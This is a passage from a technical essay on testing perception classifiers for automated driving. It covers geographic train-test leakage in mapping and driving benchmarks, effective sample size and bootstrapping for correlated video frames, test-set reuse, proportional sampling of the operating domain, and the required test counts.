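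The team made two new splits of each dataset. For the "near" split, they drew regions by hand and assigned about 70% of the frames to training and 15% each to validation and testing. Each set includes parts of every city and a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. For nuScenes, they also balanced weather and time of day, and cut a sequence in two where it crossed a border. About 1% of the validation and test frames in nuScenes, and none in Argoverse 2, remained within 5 metres of a training frame. Removing every evaluation frame within 60 metres of a training frame barely changed the scores.

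The "far" split holds out whole cities or districts, and its results are averages over two divisions of nuScenes and three of Argoverse 2. Both nuScenes divisions train on Boston and part of Singapore and test on other parts of Singapore, so even the "far" test data come from a city used in training.

| Dataset and method | Original split | Near split | Far split |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, MapTR | 48.8 | 19.0 | 14.9 |
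| nuScenes, MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 21.4 |
| nuScenes, StreamMapNet | 62.6 | 26.1 | 21.3 |
| Argoverse 2, MapTR | 63.6 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 | 65.3 (test) | 55.2 (test) | 45.5 |
| Argoverse 2, StreamMapNet | 60.8 (test) | 52.6 (test) | 46.6 |

The figures are validation mAP unless marked otherwise. On the nuScenes test set, MapTRv2 fell further, by 46.5 points, from 72.7 to 26.2. Across the methods tested, the average loss on the near split was more than 35 points for nuScenes and 12 for Argoverse 2.

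Each column uses different training and test streets, so harder scenes could explain part of the fall, but there is also direct evidence of memorisation. On the original split, MapTR correctly drew a side road that none of its cameras could see, using only the current frame. When MapTRv2 was trained on four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives, with a similar number of training steps, its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the near split. More pictures of the same streets evidently help a model recall those streets but barely improve its ability to map others.

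The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, but two conclusions about how to design them changed. The first concerned "lifting", the step that converts camera features into a view from above. A technique called GKT had worked best in the MapTR paper. On the near split of nuScenes, GKT scored 19.0, behind BEVFormer at 20.6 and LSS at 21.0, though these differences are too small to show which is best. The second concerned depth supervision, which trains the model to estimate distances as a side task. It had raised MapTRv2's score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split. On the near split, it brought no significant gain on nuScenes, and the score on Argoverse 2 was 48.8 with or without it. Depth supervision still seemed to help a little in combination with other side tasks.

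How much a score falls also depends on where the borders run. *Unveiling the Hidden* (2024) reports that MapTRv2 scores 36.6 on a different geographical split of nuScenes, proposed with StreamMapNet, which is ten points higher than on the near split. *MapLightning* (2026), which uses the near split by default, found that the StreamMapNet split still has an overlap of 2.1%. That overlap is probably too small to explain the ten-point difference, so the choice of neighbourhoods must matter as well.

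Models have since improved on new streets, partly because researchers have given them more input data. *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) combined vehicle cameras with aerial photographs and reached 54.7 on a geographical split where the camera-only StreamMapNet scored 34.1. Researchers still use the original split, however. *ReSMap* (2026) reports 84.9 on it, but also gives results on separated streets and warns that the overlap may overstate performance. A newer dataset, KITScenes, was designed with separated streets from the start. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its training scenes are at least 40 metres from validation scenes and 50 metres from test scenes, and that the test maps are withheld.

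### Comparing two models on the same scenes

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, using end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. In NAVSIM, the benchmark they examined, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained one copy of each model on the original split and another on a geographical split, then tested both on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The first copy had often seen the same places on other drives, and the second had not.

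The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 100 and covers collisions, staying on the road and progress. DiffusionDrive scored 87.5 with the original training data and 81.4 with the geographical data, a loss of 6.1 points. Two other models, LTF and DrivoR, lost 3.8 and 3.4 points. A baseline with no cameras or other external sensors lost 1.5 points. Because it can't recognise places, its loss roughly indicates how much the change of training data matters apart from memory.

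The team then split the scenes by whether one of the original training drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive's two copies differed by 6.9 points on scenes where one had, and by 0.7 points on the rest. The 95% interval for the smaller difference includes zero. The original training data had therefore improved the model's driving mainly on the routes they covered.

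Scoring each copy only on its own test set would have hidden most of this. LTF's score would have fallen by only 0.3 points, from 80.7 to 80.4, because the two test sets differ in difficulty. Such a difference could just as easily exaggerate a loss, so the 46.5-point loss on nuScenes may not all be due to memorisation.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) report contrary evidence in *Driving on Memory*. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model only on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's second version, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Holding out two towns in Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, made almost no difference. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for the model's performance.

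Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and LTF. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere, while the baseline without sensors lost 3.3 in Pittsburgh. The two teams' results may differ because they used different models for this test, or because NAVSIM's second version includes rendered views from positions where no vehicle drove, which may make a remembered location less useful. Nobody has yet run the comparison that would separate these explanations. Poh's evidence is more relevant to perception test sets, which normally contain recorded scenes.

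### Do object detectors benefit too?

*Polymap* (2025) states the common view that overlapping streets do not affect object detection or tracking, because different objects may appear on the same road at different times. Lilja and colleagues also regard a split by time as a fair way to test detectors. Their own result concerns mapping roads, which stay in place, so it does not show that published detection scores are inflated by anything like 40 points.

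A detector's test score may be too high if the training and test images come from the same places, because some of what it must classify correctly stays in place, such as a statue that looks like a person or a bus shelter that hides people. A model trained on images of the statue, labelled as background, may avoid a false alarm there but raise one at a different statue. Cars parked for days could also appear in both sets.

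The available measurements suggest that testing a model in places it saw during training inflates its scores, but they don't establish by how much. Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and draws maps, on nuScenes. When the training and test scenes came from separate places, its mapping score fell by 59%, and its average precision for object detection fell from 41.8 to 32.8. But the split also changed the test scenes, and a single network learned both tasks, so some of the fall in detection may have come from harder scenes or from the poorer mapping.

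Leakage can also enter through a component trained for another purpose. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, examined detectors that locate cars in three dimensions from a single camera image. These detectors first use a separate network to estimate the distance of every pixel. On the KITTI dataset, the usual training images for that network included 1,226 (32.5%) of the 3,769 images in the detection validation set. PatchNet, one of these detectors, scored 18.2 on validation images of moderate difficulty but 8.7 on the official test set.

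The team retrained the distance network without any image taken within 200 metres of a detection image. PatchNet's validation score fell to 10.6, while its test score fell only to 7.4, as one would expect if the shared images had inflated the validation score. But a large gap remained for easy cars, with scores of 20.8 on validation and 10.9 on the test set. The team suspected that similar-looking streets might be the cause but did not confirm it. An engineer checking for leakage therefore has to trace the training data of every network in the system, and even fully separating the images by distance may not remove the whole gap.

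To answer this question for a pedestrian classifier, someone would have to follow Poh's design. They would train two models on different training sets of similar size and content, test both on the same test set, and report separate results for places that one of the models had seen in training.

### How many independent cases a video holds

Even without leakage, the frames in a test set may not be independent. For example, a test set the size of the nuScenes validation set has 6,000 frames, but they come from 150 sequences of 40 frames each. If a parked van hides a pedestrian in one frame, it probably hides her in the next, and the classifier will miss her in both. An engineer therefore learns much less from 40 misses in one sequence than from 40 misses in different places.

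The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the related ones. To derive it, suppose the $n$ frames form groups of $m$. Let each frame's record be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the error rate is $e$, each record has variance $\sigma^2 = e(1-e)$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the records of any two frames in the same group, and assume that different groups are independent.

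The variance of the number of errors in one group is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each covariance being $r\sigma^2$:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

There are $n/m$ independent groups, so the total number of errors has variance $n\sigma^2[1+(m-1)r]$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the measured error rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

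With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent cases, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5 in the example, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, and the 6,000 frames estimate the error rate about as precisely as 293 independent cases would. At an error rate of 5%, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and $e_L$) rises from 0.28 to 1.27 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval should run from 2.5% to 7.5%, but the engineer would get 4.4% to 5.6% by treating the frames as independent.

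Labelling more frames from the same sequences adds little information. With five times as many frames per sequence and the same correlation, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 299 independent cases, up from 293. Spreading the original 6,000 frames over 300 sequences of 20 frames raises the effective number to 571, though the extra drives are expensive.

The value of 0.5 for $r$ is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. With $r$ = 0.05, the same 6,000 frames are equivalent to about 2,000 independent cases. $r$ measures how strongly the errors are correlated, which may differ from how similar the images look. An engineer can estimate it from the test results. If error rates vary much more between sequences than chance would produce, the correlation is high. The correlation may also differ between rare and common errors, so an estimate from all frames might not apply to missed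 pedestrians at night.

### Resampling whole drives

A single value of $r$ is a simplification, because real sequences differ in length and frames close in time are more alike than frames far apart. The bootstrap avoids this simplification. In its basic form, a computer draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the original size, then calculates the error rate on that set. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the error rates indicates the uncertainty.

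For video, the computer should draw whole sequences or drives, with all their frames. With 150 sequences, each new set contains 150 draws, so some sequences appear more than once and others not at all. After 2,000 repetitions, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is an approximate 95% interval. Drawing individual frames instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow again.

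Poh and colleagues resampled whole drives 2,000 times for this reason. They used the same resampled drives for both models in a comparison, so an unusually hard drive affected both scores and its effect largely cancelled out of the difference. They estimated DiffusionDrive's loss at 6.0 points, calculated from unrounded scores, with an interval from about 4.7 to 7.6.

The engineer still has to choose the right group. Sequences from one afternoon's drive share the weather, the camera and perhaps a dirty lens, and drives months apart may pass the same difficult junction. Lilja and colleagues note that frames within each set cluster at junctions, where vehicles wait or move slowly, and they did not correct for this in their new splits. The safest choice is the largest group within which errors are likely to be related, but that may leave few groups. With only five or ten groups, the bootstrap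 is itself unreliable because it can only resample the recorded drives.

### Choosing models on the test set

The interval also assumes a model fixed in advance, but engineers usually try many versions. Suppose a team tests 100 models on 2,000 independent cases, and every model has a true error rate of 5%. If the models err independently of one another, the lowest measured error rate will average about 3.8%, even though no model is better than the others. With 293 independent cases, it would average roughly 2%. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller.

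Repeated testing can inflate the accuracy estimate more when a team uses each result to design the next model. The team keeps the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes help only on these particular test cases. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes this from designing all the models in advance and testing them together, which causes little concern with the ten thousand or more test cases typical in machine learning. A textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), recommends keeping the test set "in a 'vault'" until the end of the analysis.

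In practice, reusing test data has often done little damage. The largest study, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), covers 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout and can adapt to them, but the private scores stay hidden until the end. If competitors had fitted their models to the public part, public scores would be better than private ones.

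The team looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of them, public and private accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average. The five with larger gaps all had very small test sets or flawed splits. Even in the most popular competition, with more than 35,000 submissions, public scores closely matched private ones. In another competition, public accuracy was about one percentage point higher than private accuracy among the top tenth of submissions. Statistical tests also showed more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, though it was typically under one percentage point.

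One of the five exceptions had about 4,000 test cases, all brain recordings from seven people. If the correlation within each person's recordings were only 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 69. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against this kind of overfitting. For road video, it seems sensible to apply that figure to the effective sample size. If each sequence had 40 frames, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same sequence, an effective sample size of 10,000 would require 205,000 frames from 5,125 sequences.

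Later work has mostly supported the reassuring result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) expresses deep surprise that reuse had done so little harm, and adds that image classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. But a stable ranking doesn't guarantee an accurate error rate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for the best training settings and found that the search had adapted too closely to its validation data, at least to some degree, in about 40% of runs. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes, so a classifier that only decides between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" gets little of that protection.

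Kaggle's random division is also limited for road data, because frames from one drive could fall into both the public and private parts. A model adapted to the public frames would then do well on the private ones too, and comparing the two scores would show no overfitting. To check its own test set, a team should therefore hold back whole drives, preferably from places absent from training, and score only the final model on them.

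## First view: sample the operating domain in proportion

A manufacturer that promises 99% accuracy is making a claim about all the inputs that the classifier will receive in a certain kind of vehicle, in a certain region, over a certain period. Supporters of the first of four views on how to estimate the field error rate therefore want testers to draw cases from this population in proportion to how often each kind occurs, or to weight the results to match it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about any AI system in use in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They argue that a claim is incomplete if it omits the conditions of deployment, because those conditions define the population it covers.

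Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues for this view from the nature of neural networks. If a network labels a cat as a dog, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and people can probably always find some input that it gets wrong. Testers therefore learn little from a single failure, and a sensible requirement has to concern a failure rate over a defined population. Random sampling from the field also means testers don't need to know which conditions are difficult, because conditions that nobody thought to list appear in the sample about as often as they do on the road.

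According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also anticipates that developers will sample their data from a prescribed distribution of inputs. Developers could check this with goodness-of-fit tests, which compare observed counts with expected ones.

### One classifier, three accuracies

Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its seller promises a German customer 90% accuracy. The customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 images.

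| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester approves the classifier and the second rejects it, although neither has judged any image wrongly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and the classifier is 90.7% accurate on a test set with that ratio.

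Each tester could have reached 90.7% with the images already chosen. To see how, divide the field into strata, which are groups of cases that share a condition. Let $w_h$ be the share of field inputs that fall in stratum $h$, and let $e_h$ be the classifier's error rate there. Out of $N$ field inputs, $Nw_h$ belong to the stratum and the classifier gets $Nw_he_h$ of them wrong. Adding up the strata and dividing by $N$ gives the field error rate:

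$$e_F = \sum_h w_h e_h.$$

The weighted estimator replaces each unknown $e_h$ with the measured error rate $s_h$. For both testers it gives 3/7 × 15% + 4/7 × 5% = 9.3%, or an accuracy of 90.7%.

Weighting corrects the proportions but can cost precision. If stratum $h$ contains $n_h$ independent test cases, the variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\, e_h(1-e_h)}{n_h}.$$

The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the first tester, whose estimate depends heavily on only 100 dogs, and 1.3 points for the second. With a test set in the German proportions, it would be 0.9 points. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) recommends Neyman allocation, a standard method that minimises the variance by making each $n_h$ proportional to $w_h\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}$, although the paper's printed formula leaves out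 the square root. Here the method would give 551 dogs and 449 cats, and the standard error would be hardly lower than with the German proportions.

In the earlier day-and-night example, the error rate is 2% by day and 12% by night, and 30% of field images are taken at night. Weighting the two rates by their shares of field images gives the field error rate of 5.0% and removes the 2-point shift term. This works only because the error rate within each stratum is the same in the test as in the field. Weighting doesn't correct wrong labels, and it can't estimate the error rate for a stratum with no test cases.

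### Modelling an operating domain

Road and rail traffic involve far more than two strata. Wiesbrock handles them with a "probabilistically extended ontology", a structured description of the operating domain with a probability attached to every kind of situation in it.

The first step is to write an ontology, which lists the things that may appear, such as tracks, signals and weather, with their attributes and a few possible values for each. Rainfall, for example, might be none, rain, heavy rain or snow. Choosing one value for every attribute defines a class of situations, and these classes divide up the whole operating domain.

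The modeller then adds marginal frequencies, meaning how often each value occurs regardless of everything else. Many are easy to look up. For example, weather services publish the frequency of fog. Wind speeds in Germany follow a well-known family of curves, so a computer can recalculate the share of "strong" wind whenever someone moves the boundary between strong and moderate.

Marginal frequencies don't determine how often values occur together. Suppose 30% of driving is at night and 20% is in rain. Rainy nights make up 6% of driving if the two are independent, but 10% if half of the rainy driving is at night. Wiesbrock therefore has the modeller describe dependencies in simple terms, either as logical rules, such as "no snow when it is warm", or as approximate curves, such as temperature rising towards midday and falling again. An algorithm looks for joint frequencies that preserve all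 the marginal frequencies and lie as close as possible to the stated relationship, which a noise setting can loosen. The result is a Bayesian network, a chain of conditional probabilities from which a computer can draw abstract test cases. A simulator turns each one into a concrete scene.

Someone must also decide how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the classifier probably has the same failure rate on every case within a class. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

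The rule matters less if the cases within each class are random draws from the field, because the measured rate is then right on average even if some cases are harder than others. But testers often use whatever images fit the class, and Wiesbrock's simulation draws exact values uniformly from a range, so a "fast" vehicle is as likely to travel at 60 km/h as at 140. Suppose the 12% error rate at night averages 6% on lit streets and 24% on unlit ones, with a third of night images in the field coming from unlit streets. If all the night images in the test come from lit streets, the weighted estimate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2% instead of 5.0%.

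Finer classes reduce this problem but leave fewer tests in each. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest assigning a failure rate of $1/(n+1)$ to a class with $n$ tests and no failures. With 32 classes of 50 tests each and no failures, this rule gives an overall error rate of about 2%. If the 1,600 cases were instead drawn independently and in proportion, passing all of them would support a claim of an error rate below 0.2%.

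Wiesbrock and Großmann tried the approach on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, such as age and clothing, for which the developer's accuracy was about 95.5%. Test sets that sampled the combinations evenly, as combinatorial tests do, gave clearly different results. Test sets that matched the marginal frequencies came much closer to the developer's figure, and adding dependencies brought the results closer still. It made little difference whether they took the frequencies from the dataset itself or from public statistics and their own experience. The experiment shows that rough frequencies are enough to reproduce a developer's figure, but not whether that figure holds in the field, because all the test images came from the training dataset.

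Grube, Massah and colleagues also found, in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (2024), that the make-up of the test data strongly affected the results. In *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies a basis for systematic testing of ML-based systems* (2024), Wiesbrock and Großmann applied the modelling idea to published descriptions of road driving. Wiesbrock's 2026 report leaves an in-depth trial on a specific AI system and a comparison with conventional methods to future work.

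### How many tests are enough

The smallest test that can support a claimed error rate is one without any failures. If the true error rate is $p_0$, the chance that the classifier gets $n$ independent cases right is $(1-p_0)^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

Claiming an error rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires 2,995 cases with no failures, and claiming one below 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. The required number of cases is approximately $3/p_0$.

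This test is hard on good classifiers. One with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through 2,995 cases without a failure only about 22% of the time. Wiesbrock's stopping rule avoids this by allowing some failures. The tester supposes that the true rate $p$ is about half the permitted rate $p_0$, then chooses an acceptable chance $\alpha$ of rejecting such a classifier and an acceptable chance $\beta$ of accepting one whose rate is really $p_0$. A single test result has standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at the supposed rate and $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ at the permitted one. The number of cases is

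$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,\sigma + b\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ and $\beta$ respectively, or 1.645 for 5%. With $p_0$ at 1 in 1,000 and both chances at 5%, the tester needs about 31,500 cases and accepts the classifier if it fails on no more than 22. This is more than ten times the size of the zero-failure test.

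Less demanding claims can also require large tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann consider a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point, within one class of situations. They calculate that a tester needs 9,326 cases, with at most 513 failures, even when accepting a 20% risk of each kind of wrong decision. They consider such numbers excessive for a whole operating domain and suggest stratified sampling and simulated images. Simulation makes cases easier to obtain, but the error rate then describes performance on simulated images.

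These counts assume independent cases and correct labels. With 40 video frames per sequence and a correlation of 0.5 between errors in the same sequence, as in the earlier example, matching 2,995 independent cases takes roughly 61,000 frames. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier would appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 cases, so someone has to check every apparent failure before counting it.

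Some requirements must also hold for each group separately. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million and the system appears to pass. He therefore applies the limit to each group, with the other conditions sampled in the proportions that apply to that group. A zero-failure test would then need about 300 million cases per group, far more than anyone could photograph and label.

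### Measuring the distance from the field

ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) is an international specification for AI in the safety-related systems of production road vehicles. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of representativeness, which requires that the distribution of the data "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured" and that the data are free of biases.

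*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), an earlier proposal for aircraft and other certified systems, also recommends drawing samples independently from a single distribution and recording them with equipment as close as possible to the equipment in use. However, it allows some deliberate bias for safety. Practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) used "representative" more loosely, to mean that the data covered the situations in which the system must behave safely.

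The ISO definition, as quoted, doesn't include a measure of how well two distributions correspond. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If $t_h$ is the share of test cases in stratum $h$, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h |t_h - w_h|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for two sets with no condition in common. The table splits the earlier day-and-night example by weather, again with invented figures.

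| Condition | Test share | Field share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Day, rain | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Night, dry | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Night, rain | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so $D$ is 0.20. To match the field, a tester would have to replace 20% of the test cases with cases from other rows.

This interpretation connects the distance to the error rate. If the classifier's error rate within each row is the same in the test as in the field, replacing one case with another changes the expected error by at most the difference between the highest and lowest row error rates, so the shift term is at most $D$ times that difference. With error rates of 2% by day and 12% by night, the limit is 0.20 × 10 = 2 points, which equals the shift term in this example.

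A distance that looks negligible may still be too large for a strict reliability claim. If $D$ is 0.002 and the classifier always fails in the under-represented condition, the field error rate could be up to 0.2 percentage points higher than the test error rate. That difference is twice the total error rate allowed for a classifier that may err once in 1,000 cases.

### When nobody knows the field frequencies

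Calculating $D$ requires the field shares, which testers can only estimate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that combines a prior guess with field observations and reports the distance as an interval. They compare only conditions within both the ODD and the target domain, so the distance does not measure how often vehicles leave the ODD.

The tester starts with a guess $y_h$ at the field share of each condition and gives it a strength $k$, the number of observations that the guess is worth. If the tester then observes $N$ field cases, of which $x_h$ fall in condition $h$, the estimated share is

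$$\hat w_h = \frac{k\,y_h + x_h}{k+N}.$$

Nobody knows exactly how much weight to give the guess, so the tester calculates the distance at the lowest and highest credible values of $k$. Suppose the tester guesses that 10% of driving takes place on rainy nights, then finds 4 such cases among 100 field observations. With $k$ between 5 and 20, the estimated share lies between 4.3% and 5.0%. With 40 cases among 1,000, it would lie between 4.0% and 4.1%.

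These intervals reflect only uncertainty about the prior guess. They leave out chance variation in the observations, which matters more here because 4 cases out of 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The team's full model includes this variation, but the reported distances use only the average of each estimated share, so the intervals understate the total uncertainty about the field.

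To illustrate the method, the team defined 32 conditions by combining five factors with two values each: weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. They generated a suite of 1,600 scenarios and made difficult conditions more common than in their prior guess, for instance by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its usual weight. The distance between suite and field was still between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they concluded that the suite was "highly representative".

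Such a small distance is surprising for a suite that they had built to differ from the field. They list no separate set of field observations, and the pattern of their results suggests that the suite's own 1,600 counts served as the observations. In that case $x_h = 1600\,t_h$, and the formula for the estimated share gives

$$t_h - \hat w_h = \frac{k}{k+1600}\,(t_h - y_h).$$

The reported distance would then be $k/(k+1600)$ times the distance between the suite and the prior guess. That second distance is constant, so dividing each reported distance by $k/(k+1600)$ should always give the same number.

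| Prior strength, $k$ | Reported distance | $k/(k+1600)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00312 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00621 | 0.365 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.00929 | 0.334 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.01235 | 0.366 |

Three of the four ratios agree almost perfectly. The value for $k$ = 15 fits less well, since the pattern predicts about 0.0034. The constant is 0.37, but the published frequencies and weights imply a distance of about 0.11 between the suite and the prior guess. Some detail of the calculation must therefore differ from its description, and the explanation remains an inference. Still, the reported distances shrink almost to nothing as $k$ approaches zero, which would not have happened if the field observations had different proportions from the suite.

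If the inference is right, the example mostly compares the suite with itself. With 1,600 such counts and a prior strength of at most 20, the distance cannot exceed 20/1,620, or about 0.012. Even a suite of only clear daytime motorway scenes would have looked highly representative. Comparing the suite with the prior guess is more informative, and gives a distance at least twenty times the largest figure reported. The method could still work well with separate field data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that suites and field estimates often come from the same limited dataset, and plan to address this in later work.

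### Where the frequencies come from

The main objection to proportional sampling is that field frequencies are estimates and keep changing. A robotaxi company may expand into a rainier city, or customers may start using a motorway feature on country roads. Even the dog-and-cat example depends on a questionable frequency, because Wiesbrock's ratio of three to four describes animals, but the classifier labels photographs. If people photograph each dog twice as often as each cat, dogs appear in 60% of the pictures and the accuracy is 89%, below the 90% the seller promised.

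Supporters reply that a rough frequency is better than an arbitrary one, and that good sources exist. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest national traffic surveys and weather archives, and mention earlier work that combined these with digital maps and accident databases. Where such data are missing, experts can give ranges. Testers have to use these sources with care, because a weather station records the share of hours with rain, while a tester needs the share of driving done in rain. Separate traffic and weather data also provide little information about how traffic and weather conditions occur together.

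Recordings from vehicles in use show conditions in combination, but they have gaps. A product owner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* pointed out that the most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so those crashes never reach the dataset. Lin and colleagues note that companies choose different routes and vehicles and log different data. They also warn that the operator usually has the most complete data and may have an interest in the result.

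With enough recordings, a team can sample from them directly instead of modelling the domain. Software engineers call this operational testing. To estimate how reliable an ordinary program will be after release, they have long built tests from an operational profile, a probabilistic description of expected use, as *DeepSample* (2024) recounts. For a perception classifier, the unlabelled recordings replace the profile, and the main expense is labelling the sample.

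*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) points out that a representative sample reveals few failures when the classifier is good, while a search for failures gives an unrepresentative sample. It proposes sampling likely failures more often and correcting for this in the estimate. Suppose a classifier is unsure about 10,000 of 100,000 field images, and gets 41% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 5%. Labelling 1,000 random images would reveal about 50 errors, with a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. Labelling 500 from each group would reveal about 210 errors, and the weighted estimate would have a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) also aims to reduce the number of labels, but uses the network's internal representation of the images to choose a small sample.

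Sensitivity analysis shows how much uncertain frequencies matter for a particular classifier. In the day-and-night example, the estimated error rate is 2% plus 10 percentage points times the share of driving done at night. If that share could be anything from 20% to 40%, the estimate ranges from 4% to 6%. For a classifier with error rates of 4.5% by day and 5.5% by night, the estimate would range only from 4.7% to 4.9%. When frequencies change, the team can recalculate the estimate without labelling new data, as long as the error rate within each stratum stays the same.

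The calculation gives much less assurance about conditions missing from the test. If 1% of driving takes place in such conditions, the classifier could be wrong on all of it, which would add as much as one percentage point to the field error rate. A team that expects an error rate of about 5% may be able to accept that increase, but it is ten times the total error rate permitted by a claim of 1 in 1,000.

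## Second view: cover the operating conditions deliberately

Suppose that one pedestrian scene in a thousand is at a tunnel exit in low sun, and that a classifier misses every pedestrian there. A test set of 1,000 pedestrian scenes, sampled at the rates found in the field, has a 37% chance of containing no such scene. If it contains one, the miss lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Supporters of the second view therefore want testers to list the conditions in which the classifier has to work, deliberately include each one in the test set, and report the results for each separately.

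Good performance elsewhere doesn't protect the pedestrian at the tunnel exit. With separate results for each condition, engineers can also see which condition needs more training data or should be removed from the ODD, which they can't see from an average. Testers can start before anyone knows how often each condition occurs, whereas the weighted estimator in the previous section depends on those frequencies.

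Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, take this position in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They write that verification concerns each individual test rather than an aggregate statistic. They assume that a safety-critical test set must contain every known relevant effect and may also need combinations of effects.

Engineers have long asked for something similar from ordinary software, where tests must exercise the conditions and decisions in the code. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the code-coverage criterion for life-critical aviation software doesn't fit neural networks. Because the input is what matters for a network, they instead measure how well the data cover the possible inputs.

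### Factors and levels

To measure coverage, testers break the operational design domain (ODD) into factors, such as weather, and give each factor a few levels, such as dry, rain and snow. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, uses six factors for one of its requirements: the pedestrian's starting position (3 levels), distance (3), appearance (6), speed (3) and crossing angle (5), and the car's speed (3). Distance is continuous, so the team divided it into ranges of under 25 metres, 25 to 50 metres, and over 50 metres.

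The operating conditions to cover depend on the vehicle. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) finds that existing datasets only partly cover the urban operational design domains of heavy trucks and trams, whose size and sensor positions differ from those of cars.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as factors are added. The six factors above have 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. In general, $k$ factors with $v$ levels each have $v^k$ combinations, so ten factors with four levels each have more than a million.

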